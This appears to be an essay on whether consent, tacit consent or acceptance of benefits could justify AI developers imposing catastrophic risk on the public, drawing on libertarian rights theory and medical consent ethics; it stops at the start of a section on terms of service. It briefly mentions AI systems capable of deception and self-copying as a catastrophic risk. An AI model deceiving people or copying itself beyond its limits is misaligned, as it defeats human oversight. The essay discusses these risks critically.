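# Consent, Tacit Consent and Acceptance of Benefits as Grounds for Imposing AI Risk

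## What consent does, and what makes it valid for a risk

When a person consents to an act, they permit something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient commits an assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Libertarian philosophers, and others in the tradition of John Locke who hold that each person has rights over their own body and property, think that nobody may put another person at serious risk without that person's consent. The companies that build the most capable AI systems put nearly everyone at some risk, and they have asked almost nobody for consent. People do, however, click through terms of service, trade in markets, keep silent, enjoy the benefits of AI and vote, and they might well agree to the risk if asked. Whether any of this permits the risk depends on what consent does and what makes it valid.

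In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts with a hypothetical taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Häggström grants that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of a new model, and GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, though eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. But unlike the driver, who asked first, Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he might be risking.

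### The size of the risk

Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from developing and deploying the most capable AI systems. Creating this risk is a form of risk imposition, which means acting so that another person faces a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who jumps a gap and lands safely has still imposed a risk on any passengers.

Estimates of frontier AI risk run from a few per cent to near certainty, partly because they measure different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses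 that large. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. Even with practical safeguards, they put five of the risks above 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures average the experts' beliefs and are not measured frequencies. The experts judged the general public and AI users most exposed, but held developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks.

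Extinction is a much narrower event. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double digits. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that artificial general intelligence eventually destroys civilization at almost 100%, according to the host's introduction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

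### Consent as a waiver

Each passenger in the taxi has a claim against the driver that he not gamble with their life. Consent gives up such a claim, which is why philosophers call it a waiver. Suppose A has a claim that B not do X, so B owes it to A to refrain. If A consents to B doing X, A no longer has that claim, and B has a licence, a moral permission to do what would otherwise wrong A. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes the same change from B's side, saying that consent of this kind releases people from duties. A waiver covers only a particular act by a particular person, so a passenger who consents to this driver's gamble does not release other drivers from their duties.

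Consent is also only one source of permission among several. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example that taking your mug without asking would ordinarily wrong you, but I might be justified in taking it if I needed it to save a life and you would hardly miss it. An act can also be wrong even when the people at risk have consented. Passengers who agree to the jump give up their own complaint, but the driver may still be doing something wrong, for instance to the ship's crew. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, accordingly places the main moral significance of consent in what it changes between the people concerned. Showing that nobody consented to frontier AI risk therefore does not establish that imposing it is wrong all things considered, though for a strict libertarian it comes close.

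Consent also determines who bears the risk of a mistake. Suppose, as Bolinger does, that permission depended only on what people truly want. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need, and after she performs it, he discovers that he never really wanted it. Beth has then wronged him and owes him compensation, even though she could not have detected the error. A careful surgeon would therefore refuse to operate. Valid consent moves this moral risk from Beth to Arnold, so that even if he has misread his own wishes, she has not wronged him and owes him nothing. Similarly, if AI causes a disaster, the developers have wronged the people who suffer it and owe them compensation, unless the public validly consented to the risk.

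Express consent waives a claim in words or by an agreed sign, such as a signature or a click. Tacit consent is equally real, but is given through silence or conduct in a setting where these count as a sign of agreement. A patient who sees the needle and holds out an arm has consented to the injection. Silence counts as consent only in settings that meet certain conditions. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not given. Doctors appeal to it when they treat an unconscious stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, some bioethicists regard talk of "presumed" consent in such cases as a fiction. It is a fiction if it means that the patient actually consented, because she has waived nothing. If the doctor may treat her, it is because she would have agreed or because she badly needs the treatment.

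Accepting a benefit is not consent, because a person can use a product every day while objecting to how its maker behaves. If accepting the benefit still creates a duty, some other principle has to explain why. The usual candidate is the principle of fair play, under which those who benefit from others' cooperation owe their share of its burdens.

### The tests

A person can appear to consent without waiving any right. Medical ethicists have worked out the reasons in the most detail, but the taxi example is enough to illustrate them.

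Valid consent requires competence, the capacity to make the decision in question. A six-year-old passenger cannot validly consent to a risk, however eagerly she agrees. Competence comes in degrees, and graver decisions may require more of it. When a patient lacks competence, someone else decides for them or follows instructions the patient gave earlier. Frontier AI risk also falls on children, so anyone who claims that consent permits imposing it has to say who may decide for them.

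The information requirement is more disputed. Lying about something that matters to the decision makes consent invalid, as when a driver falsely says the jump is perfectly safe. Leaving information out can also make it invalid, but it is hard to say which information must be disclosed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own, perhaps unusual, values. American and English courts have largely moved away from professional custom. Most bioethicists add that the patient must understand what she is told, because otherwise it doesn't inform her.

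A person who gives consent is responsible for finding out some of the facts she lacks. Pattinson, in *Consent and Informational Responsibility*, proposes that whoever relies on her consent has a duty to supply a fact when four conditions hold: her important interests depend on it, he can supply it and ought to realise that she needs it, supplying it would not burden him unreasonably, and she has done what she reasonably could to find it out herself. All four seem to hold for a developer with unpublished results from dangerous-capability tests, since the public cannot run the tests and may have important interests that depend on the results. It is arguable whether the burden of disclosure would be reasonable, because some results would help an attacker.

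A driver who threatens to leave the family on the hard shoulder unless they agree does not get voluntary consent. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. But consent can seem involuntary even without a threat, because refusing would be so bad. Many people feel that a poor man has no real choice if he can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rich woman whose only hope is an equally unpleasant drug has no real choice either, and nobody thinks her doctor must withhold it. One possible answer is that consent is invalid when the person making the offer has unfairly reduced the options, but not when illness has reduced them. Dougherty, in a paper on consent given while the future is unknown, raises the related case of someone who agrees because she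 believes that refusing is also risky.

Suppose an AI developer tells people that if they refuse permission, a less careful rival will build the same system. If the developer did not help create that situation, their agreement might still be free. But if the developer helped start the race and is speeding it up, it has narrowed their options, and the agreement looks much less free. Refusal must also have some effect. A driver who asks passengers for permission while already accelerating has not left the decision to them. Häggström doubts that the freedom to refuse could mean giving each individual a veto, which would block almost any large project, and looks to elections instead.

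Anyone who relies on consent also has to be able to tell that it was given. Some philosophers hold that consent is purely a state of mind, and that words are only evidence of it. Bolinger objects that nobody could then tell whether they had permission. On her account, a person consents either by meeting whatever the correct theory of consent requires or by communicating that they have done so and not retracting it. Communicating can be enough even without the inner decision. Someone who says "feel free to borrow my car" without thinking cannot complain that a flatmate took it.

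Because this makes it possible to consent by accident, Bolinger limits which behaviour can count as consent. It must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent to the act in question, and members must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. A mistaken belief that someone has consented does not replace consent, even if the belief is reasonable. If a nurse hands a doctor a consent form that has a patient's name on it by mistake, and the doctor operates, she is blameless but has still wronged the patient and owes him compensation.

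A weak signal of consent is also not enough when a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to the person whose consent is in doubt, and a stronger signal is easily available. For example, apparent flirting does not license intimacy when one could simply ask. With frontier AI too, the harm from wrongly assuming consent would be serious and would fall mostly on the people exposed to the risk. Conduct that might indicate agreement is therefore poor ground for imposing that risk where developers could ask directly. Developers may reply that they cannot easily ask billions of people, but they could at least ask their own customers without much difficulty.

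The last test is scope, meaning which acts, risks and persons the consent covers. The passengers' consent covers this bridge and this evening. It does not cover the ship's crew, who are bystanders exposed to the risk without any dealings with the driver. It also does not cover the next bridge, which matters when risks are repeated. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Someone who accepts that risk once has not agreed to let a developer take it again with each new model. If a developer did so, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth.

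### Consenting to the risk and consenting to the harm

Consenting to a risk is different from consenting to the harm. The passenger who accepts a 1% chance of death waives her claim against being exposed to that chance, on the understanding that the driver will try to land the car. A driver who deliberately steered into the canal would be a murderer. English criminal law draws the same distinction. In *R v Dica* (2004), a man had been convicted of inflicting grievous bodily harm after infecting sexual partners with HIV. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, holding that consent to sex is not automatically consent to the risk of disease, and that whether a partner had accepted that risk was a question of fact for each case. According to the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network's summary of the ruling (2014), consent to the risk is a defence to a charge of reckless transmission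 but not to one of deliberate infection.

*Dica* distinguishes agreeing to an activity, agreeing to a danger that comes with it, and agreeing to the injury. A person can agree to the activity without knowing about the danger. In the later case of *Konzani*, which Pattinson discusses, the same court required informed consent to the risk, so a partner who did not know, directly or indirectly, of the defendant's HIV infection had not accepted the risk. Pattinson thinks this is too hard on defendants in some cases, since an adult who knows how HIV spreads can ask about infection or insist on a condom. His objection has less force for AI, because the chance that a chatbot's successors cause a catastrophe is a danger of a quite different order from using the chatbot, and the user has no comparable way to guard against it.

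A person who validly waives her claim against being put at risk may still keep other claims. If the passenger says, "Go ahead, but if we crash, you pay," she permits the jump but keeps a right to compensation. Whether consent to a risk also waives compensation depends on the terms of the consent.

### When nobody knows how large the risk is

Unlike the driver, AI developers cannot quote a figure for the risk, and they are not the first to go ahead without one. Häggström recalls that the Manhattan Project physicists thought the first nuclear test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but their report on the question ended with a call for further work. The test took place in July 1945. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that further research was needed to characterise the risks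 fully.

Some conclude that informed consent is impossible in such conditions. The Royal College of Surgeons held in 2003 that patients could not make an appropriately informed choice about face transplants without reliable data on the risks. Etye Steinberg's *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) applies the argument to AI. Some AI systems can change how they work over time, so a person cannot know at the time of agreeing what they are agreeing to in the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance and accepts that it rules out informed consent to certain kinds of AI.

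Pattinson replies that the surgeons have confused whether a patient's consent is valid with whether valid consent is enough to justify so dangerous an operation. A patient who understands everything known about the operation, including that no reliable estimate of the danger exists, is as well informed as anyone could make her, so her consent is valid. The surgeons really doubted whether that consent was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that ignorance due purely to the early stage of research is usually taken to permit informed consent. Otherwise, nobody could give informed consent to the first trial of a new drug.

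I think Pattinson is right about the operation, and his reply partly applies to AI. An unknown probability does not rule out consent. A developer who told people plainly that serious estimates of the chance of extinction run from about 3% to near certainty, and that nobody knows how to narrow the range, would have informed them. But the face-transplant patient at least knows what the surgeon is going to do. If an AI system may come to work quite differently after release, people are also uncertain about what they are consenting to, and their consent begins to resemble the blanket permission that bioethicists usually refuse to let patients give their doctors.

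Steinberg also argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, under certain institutional conditions that protect autonomy. Medical research illustrates such protection, since independent reviewers check a study for safety and participants may leave whenever they choose. AI development has few comparable safeguards. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes generative AI as an extreme case of unregulated experimentation, with no formal mechanism for weighing potential harms. Even a right to withdraw would do little to protect people once a catastrophe had begun.

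### Risks too high for consent to license

Pattinson's second question is whether fully valid consent is always enough. Many libertarians think it is, at least for risks to the person who consents, because competent adults have authority over their own bodies. Utilitarians also reject any fixed limit on risk, but because they think large enough benefits to others can outweigh any risk. Most research ethicists and review committees disagree with both. For example, a review committee would reject a trial that had a 50% risk of death for each of ten volunteers and a one in ten thousand chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness, even if the volunteers understood the odds perfectly and there were enough future patients for the expected benefit to exceed the expected loss.

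Damage to public trust in medicine cannot be the committee's whole reason for rejecting such trials, because a trial would then be acceptable if the researchers kept it secret. A better argument is that people have reason to want the power of consent when it lets them have surgery, give a kidney or take a dangerous job, but not when it lets them accept an even chance of death for a stranger's slight benefit. Because people make mistakes, that power would lead to bad decisions that harmed them more than the power could ever help them. A parallel argument is that accepting such an offer is disrespectful because it treats the person's life as if it hardly mattered.

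A libertarian can answer that rights over oneself do not depend on whether having them is good for people, and that overruling a competent adult hardly shows respect. I think the first answer is a fair objection to the argument from interests, but few people accept its implications. Even Locke denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, and Pattinson notes that English law can treat inflicting bodily harm as a crime despite the victim's valid consent.

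None of this sets a numerical limit on the risk a person can consent to, but living kidney donation offers a comparison. Donors accept a risk of death of roughly 3 to 6 in 10,000, and hardly anyone thinks they lack the power to do so. If a catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people, a given person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the dead. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 21.5%, each person's risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 37,000, far below the donor's. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 3% chance of extinction gives each person a 3% chance of dying, which is 50 to 100 times the risk a donor accepts.

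Patients do take risks of that size when the alternative is worse. Aaronson bases his 2% on similar reasoning, since he thinks that much else threatens humanity and that advanced AI might save it. In his view, people today are like a patient with a dangerous illness who is considering a dangerous operation. Those who would refuse the risk think humanity faces much less danger from other threats than this comparison implies.

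## Why rights theories of risk lead back to consent

People use toasters without asking their neighbours' permission, although toasters occasionally start fires. Rights against being put at risk therefore cannot be as strict as libertarians sometimes make them sound, and if they allow people to use toasters, they might also allow frontier AI. Libertarians and their critics have argued since the 1970s about how much risk these rights allow.

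### Railton's dilemma

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), Peter Railton argues that Lockean theories may be unable to strike a sensible balance on pollution and risk. Lockeans picture a boundary around each person's body and property. People may do as they please inside their own boundaries, but they may not enter anyone else's without consent. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of such rights, called such an entry a boundary crossing. Lockeans have usually concluded that if a factory owner stays on his own land, the government should leave him alone.

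But the smoke from his factory drifts onto other people's land. Railton imagines a gardener who sprays his lettuce with an insecticide that drifts next door, where a neighbour breathes it in and develops a nervous disorder. On a Lockean view, he says, the gardener has wronged the neighbour even if he did not mean to and could not have known, because the duty not to cross boundaries is objective. The same reasoning applies to every chimney and exhaust pipe, so a theory long associated with laissez-faire would severely restrict the freedom its defenders value.

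David Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, uses an imaginary pollutant to show how much this would prohibit. Cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories give it off, and its only effect is to make people itch once a year, more badly the more of it has landed on them. The itch is never worse than annoying. Yet if people have strict property rights in their own skin, nobody may release the pollutant without permission from everyone it lands on. Respecting those rights would shut down much of the world's economy and perhaps end most uses of fire.

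A Lockean could say instead that only actual damage violates rights, but Railton thinks this permits too much. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. The sleeper suffers no injury or fear, and nothing touches him or his property. Still, he would surely feel wronged if he found out, and a passer-by could rightly have used force to stop the man. Railton adds that the problem of unrealised risks should especially trouble anyone who thinks Lockean rights express Kant's idea of respect for persons.

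The legal philosopher Stephen Perry gives a serious argument for the retreat, which Klaus Steigleder reports in *Risk and Rights* (2012). Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, that is because a quarter of them have whatever features make the toxin dangerous. The others will stay healthy, and the 25% figure reflects only our ignorance about which men have those features. Perry concludes that a risk is not itself a harm. He does not conclude that people may impose risks freely, because he thinks everyone also has an interest in their safety being secure, and that this interest is important enough to support a right.

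Both versions of Lockeanism have strange implications for AI. If it is always wrong to cross someone's boundary without consent, a developer wrongs the people who live beside its data centre whenever exhaust from a backup generator drifts over their gardens. If only damage is wrong, a developer that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone wrongs nobody as long as no damage results.

Neera Badhwar (2018), in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, rejects the first half of Railton's argument. She asks how people can have a duty to avoid doing something they do not know they are doing. If a sudden storm sinks a ship despite the crew's best efforts, the crew have not murdered the passengers, and a man blown into your house by the wind is not a burglar. On her view, nobody violates a right without intention, foresight or negligence. The gardener may still have to pay the neighbour under strict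 liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even without fault, but this shows only that he caused the harm.

Badhwar's reply helps the innocent gardener, but it does little for a factory owner who knows what comes out of his chimney. It does even less for AI developers, because a company that checks whether its model could copy itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, has foreseen the danger.

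### How small a chance still counts?

Nobody can avoid imposing some risk, which raises Nozick's question of how slight a probability of harm still violates a person's rights. David Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* describes an answer Nozick considered, in which an act violates a person's rights if the probability of the harm multiplied by its size exceeds some fixed amount. The cutoff for probability would then be lower for worse harms. Nozick saw that the natural-rights tradition could not accept this, because it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, it has no principled way to set a minimum for harms that are merely possible.

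If stealing a penny violates a right, the fixed cutoff for expected loss must be below a penny. A one in a million chance of destroying something worth $10,000 carries an expected loss of a penny, and so does a one in a billion chance of killing someone if we value a life at $10 million. A cutoff below a penny would therefore forbid many everyday activities, but raising it enough to permit them would also permit petty theft.

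Sobel traces the trouble to two premises that libertarians tend to hold together. The first, No Lower Limit, is that any harmful boundary crossing infringes a right, however slight the harm. The second, All Infringements are Equal, is that it takes the same amount of good to justify an infringement whether it is trivial or grave. Suppose a pilot flies over a house, with a one in a trillion chance that the plane will break down and crash into the woman inside. The pilot infringes her rights under No Lower Limit, which covers risks as well as certain harms. Under the second premise, he needs as strong a justification as he would need to take her kidney. Nozick thought that perhaps only averting a catastrophe could justify that, so the pilot may not make a holiday flight. Nor may anyone throw a stick for a dog, since it might hit somebody out of sight. Sobel calls this the conflation problem,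 because the theory treats trivial and serious infringements alike.

Libertarians cannot easily drop the equality premise, because they use it to argue that the state may not take a rich person's money for the poor, just as it may not take her kidney, however little she would miss either. Peter Vallentyne, a libertarian philosopher, accepts that it would be unjust to injure one person slightly even to save millions. By contrast, Ben Bryan, in *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership* (2020), finds it hard to imagine a more plausible first principle than that one may bump into someone against his will to save a million lives.

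Sobel's own solution is to let small benefits justify small infringements, while requiring large benefits to justify large ones. This would allow the pilot to fly, but it would also allow the state to take a little money from people who will hardly notice, if others badly need it. Many libertarians would therefore rather look for a different solution.

### Waiting for proof of invasion

Murray Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, holds that the law may use force only against someone who has begun an overt act of invasion against another's person or property. A risky plan or a vague threat is not enough. Rothbard answers the objection that waiting is dangerous by saying that life is always risky and the law can only move risk from one person to another. Letting people strike first at whatever frightened them would reduce the risk from dangerous neighbours but increase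 the risk of being attacked by nervous ones.

Rothbard also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant caused a particular injury, and statistics are not enough. A man with emphysema who lives near a factory will usually lose his case, because smoking or another factory might have caused the disease. Rothbard quotes a writer who complains that victims of air pollution can almost never meet such a test, and replies that if this is true, they must accept it. He requires no proof of further harm for visible smoke and bad smells, which interfere with people's use of their property, but he counts radio waves, low-level radiation and invisible gases as invasions only once someone has proved that they do harm.

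Rothbard makes an exception for polluters who were there first. Suppose an airport opens on empty land, and a developer later builds houses nearby. Rothbard thinks the airport has acquired an easement, a property right to keep making as much noise as it made before anyone else was using the land. The residents knew about the noise when they moved in, and they can sue only if it increases. An airport that opens beside existing houses has no easement and is fully liable from the start. A factory can acquire an easement for pollution in the same way.

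Matt Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, surveys attempts by Nozick, Rothbard and Eric Mack to avoid the most implausible conclusions about pollution, and finds none of them entirely successful. In an online essay with the same title, he takes up an example from the economist David Friedman. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house is clearly an invasion. If owners have an absolute right to control their land, then shining a beam only as bright as a flashlight should count as an invasion too. Rothbard could reply, as he does about radio waves, that a faint beam does not interfere with anyone's use or enjoyment of their land. But he thought value was subjective, so if the owner says the beam does interfere, it is hard to see who else could decide that it doesn't. Jan Lester, defending libertarianism in *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression*, agrees that physical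 harm is irrelevant and says that what matters to liberty is that the victim dislikes the invasion.

Rothbard's rules are too strict about smoke, since they make even a visible wisp a wrong against everyone it reaches, and too lax about grave dangers. They would give nobody a right to stop the training of a dangerous AI system, because training is not an overt act against anybody. Victims could sue only after being harmed, which would be no remedy if the system killed everyone.

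The easement does not help AI developers either. The eight billion people at risk were here before the first large AI model, and their bodies were never unused land that a developer could claim by getting there first. Children born later did not choose to be exposed to the risk, unlike people who buy houses near the airport. Even if developers did have an easement, it would cover only the existing level of danger. It would not cover a more dangerous model, just as the airport's easement would not cover louder planes.

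### A limit on yearly risk

Gerald Sauer's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) appeared in the same issue of the Cato Journal as Rothbard's article, but Sauer thinks people may act against a risk before it does any damage. He thinks waiting is acceptable only if compensation can fully make up for the harm. The person who caused the harm may be unable to pay, and for many people no payment makes up for death or serious injury. But he also thinks people who want respect for their own projects must tolerate trivial risks from other people's projects, so he tries to define numerically which risks are trivial.

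In his view, a lifetime chance of serious injury between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is clearly too high, 1 in 100,000 is too small to complain about, and around 1 in 10,000 is doubtful. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years, so he puts the middle of his yearly scale at one in a million. If a project exposes someone to a yearly risk of serious harm of about 1 in 100,000 or more, that person may have it stopped. If the risk is around one in a million, the two sides should compromise. At 1 in ten million or less, the person has no remedy.

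Frontier AI risk can be put on the same scale. If AI gives everyone a 1% chance of death over the next ten years, spread evenly over those years, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. This is a hundred times the level at which Sauer would let a single homeowner stop a project. To get below Sauer's threshold, developers would have to bring the ten-year risk under about 1 in 10,000.

The table compares this case with Sauer's own examples and with two estimates from the experts and forecasters discussed earlier. For the 21.5% estimate, the table assumes that a catastrophe would kill a million people.

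| Risk | Yearly risk to each person | Under Sauer's limits |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's barbecue sets fire to your house and severely burns you | Less than 1 in 100 million | No remedy |
| A company's explosives shed blows up near your office | About 1 in a million | Compromise |
| 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years | About 1 in 190,000 | Between compromise and stoppable |
| A tall building without earthquake engineering falls on your house | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Stoppable |
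| 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century | About 1 in 2,500 | Stoppable |
| 1% chance of death from AI over ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | Stoppable |

The third row shows a weakness in Sauer's scheme. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 215,000 lives, yet nobody could be sure of stopping it, because the risk to each person is small. In a comment printed with the article, the economist James Johnston objects that Sauer leaves out the size of the damage. Smith credits Railton with noticing the same problem for any cutoff applied to each person's risk separately, and gives an example from David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives his one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one in a million chance. If the cutoff is between those two figures, only dumping in the pond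 violates anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

We also cannot measure the risk from a new technology the way an insurer measures the risk of fire. Sauer proposes that people who fear a project should first have to show a judge that they have reasonable grounds. If they succeed, whoever runs the project would have to show that the risk is low enough, and pay both sides' reasonable costs, since outsiders rarely have the information they would need. A company could seek a ruling in advance by submitting a detailed safety analysis, pointing to similar projects that went well, buying insurance, or first trying the technology on a small scale in a remote place. AI developers could do some of this, but a remote trial offers little protection if a model might copy itself elsewhere.

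Sauer's limits apply only to risks that people have not agreed to. He does not count the dangers that customers and employees accept, or the ordinary risks of using a road, as imposed. But he does not extend this exception to major new technologies that arrive where people already live. He argues that saying the residents have "accepted" such a risk assumes a choice they never made. Even if they would gladly choose the same risk for the same benefits, they have not accepted it, because the decision was not theirs.

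### Elbow room

Eric Mack's *Elbow Room for Rights*, which Badhwar discusses, tries to solve the problem by drawing the boundaries differently. Rights over your body and property exist so that you can live your own life. If people needed permission for every sound wave and whiff of smoke that reached a neighbour, no one could live their own life. Mack concludes that any sensible account of these rights must leave people elbow room to use them, so minor intrusions that people cannot avoid in living their lives do not count as boundary crossings.

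Badhwar argues that if a right against intrusion covered every sight, smell and sound, nobody could use any of their rights without violating somebody else's, and a right that nobody may ever use is not a right. People could not even knock on a neighbour's door to ask for consent, because the sound of the knock would be an intrusion.

Mack draws on an English nuisance case, *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), in which the court allowed ordinary activities that cause minor annoyance, such as burning leaves or emptying cesspools, provided people do them considerately. The allowance does not cover someone who burns leaves just to annoy the neighbour. Badhwar adds that new technology and new knowledge can change what counts as a mere annoyance. If scientists discovered that leaf smoke caused cancer, burning leaves would no longer count as a mere annoyance.

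People need some elbow room to live ordinary lives, which is why they may impose small risks on one another by making toast or driving past one another's houses. This does not justify frontier AI risk, which is neither minor nor an unavoidable part of ordinary life. The allowance is also fair partly because neighbours impose similar risks on one another, whereas most people do nothing that exposes AI developers to a comparable danger.

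Zwolinski finds that Nozick, Rothbard and Mack are all trying to reach a principle of "live and let live", and he would like future work to give it a firmer foundation. In *Libertarianism and pollution*, written for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, he says more bluntly that no attempted solution has come close to success. He expects any successful solution to push libertarians towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith and David Hume.

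### Weighing risks against benefits

David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, takes the opposite approach to Mack. He thinks people have a right against every risk, however small, but that others may sometimes infringe it. Suppose I need a little of a drug to save my life, and you have plenty but are away on holiday. I may take what I need, but I must compensate you afterwards, which shows that I infringed your right. McCarthy thinks an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed. For a risk, the burden is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so small risks need little justification. Speeding is usually wrong but may be permissible when driving a dying passenger to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

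Smith objects that if making toast infringes the rights of everyone next door, and a slice of toast is enough to justify it, then those rights count for very little. He also doubts that McCarthy can explain why making toast differs from Russian roulette with very low odds. Suppose one revolver in a hundred thousand has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and a man picks a revolver at random and fires it at a sleeping stranger, with a 1 in 600,000 chance of killing him. McCarthy would say that the man intends to impose the risk, whereas someone making toast merely foresees it. But if the man fires only because his toaster is broken and someone has offered him a slice of toast to do it, he too merely foresees the risk, and his act is hardly any better. Smith concludes that probability cannot be the only measure of risk, and proposes another based on how normal or abnormal the harm would be.

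Steigleder also rejects an unqualified right against risk, because it would drastically restrict what people could do. He argues that people must be free to impose some risks, because a general ban on them would take away too much freedom. In his view, other risks need a sufficient reason, because a general permission to impose them would leave everyone else too exposed.

Weighing gives AI developers an argument that does not depend on anyone's consent. If advanced AI cured enough diseases, the lives it saved might justify the risk of death it imposed. But McCarthy himself thinks that some risks are permissible only with the person's consent, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death is far larger than the one in a million he assigns to a Sunday drive. For a strict libertarian the argument is unacceptable in any case, because it makes what may happen to your body depend on benefits to other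 people, which strict rights were supposed to rule out.

### Why consent looks like the way out

Consent waives a right, so people can accept even large risks without weakening anyone's rights. The benefits to others don't have to outweigh the right, and nobody needs to find the correct cutoff for acceptable risk. One person may accept a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 while her neighbour refuses a risk of 1 in a million, and a Lockean can respect both decisions. Nozick proposed that people might also cross someone's boundaries without consent if they fully compensated that person, but this is impossible if the person dies.

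Consent is hard to get for a risk to many people because all of them must agree. Sauer points out that if the law prohibited every imposed risk, a pilot would need permission from everybody living below the route, and lighting a fire might require the consent of the whole community. A single refusal would stop either. If a developer asked all eight billion people to accept the risk from a new model, and one in a million refused, there would still be eight thousand refusals.

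Critics of strict rights take this as proof that requiring everyone's consent would paralyse society, and they are right about planes and fires. But their argument depends on the risk being so small, and the activity so common, that life would nearly stop if people had to ask for consent. The 1 in 1,000 yearly risk in the AI example is a billion times the risk that Sobel assigns to the plane. People could go on flying and making toast under a rule that required consent only for risks as large as the AI one.

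Anyone who wants to keep both strict rights and frontier AI therefore has reason to look for a kind of consent that billions of people can give without being asked directly. They might give it by buying certain products, by staying silent, or through the governments they elect. If such consent is real, it would remove the need to choose between Railton's two unattractive options.

### Permissionless innovation

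Others think it is a mistake to ask for consent at all. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the view that people should be free to try out new technologies by default. In its strictest form, nobody needs a licence until someone has shown harm. Rothbard's article gives this view a basis in rights. He thinks the courts should do nothing if it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, since it is better to let an aggressor go than to use force against an innocent person.

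There are also practical arguments against requiring prior consent. Nobody can list the dangers of a new technology in advance, so the requirement gives the most anxious people control over everyone else. The loss from stopping a useful invention is also easy to overlook, because the people it would have helped never find out. Sauer opens his article with a line from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky: "The dice should be loaded against any 'right' to protection against risk." Sauer partly agrees, and would make people who bring groundless complaints pay for the hearing, which discourages them without leaving everyone else unprotected.

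The case for waiting is strong when the harm is limited and reversible. If a new app loses people's photographs, they can complain, sue or switch to another one, and the company can fix the fault. But nobody could learn from an extinction or claim damages after it. Thierer himself makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. For frontier AI, then, the disagreement is largely about who has to make that case and how strong it must be. Rothbard would leave the whole burden of proof on the public. Under Sauer's procedure, the public would only have to show reasonable grounds for concern, and the burden would then shift to developers, who have the test results.

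Defenders of permissionless innovation can add that nobody forces people to use AI, and that a great many have chosen to. But they are then claiming that the users of AI products have already consented, rather than arguing that developers can do without consent.

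## Agreeing to the terms of an AI product

Anyone who uses ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI. They have agreed to its written terms, and people who dislike the terms can choose not to use the product. Hardly anyone else exposed to frontier AI risk has come so close to giving express consent, so if any large group has authorized the risk, it should be ChatGPT's users.

### What users accept

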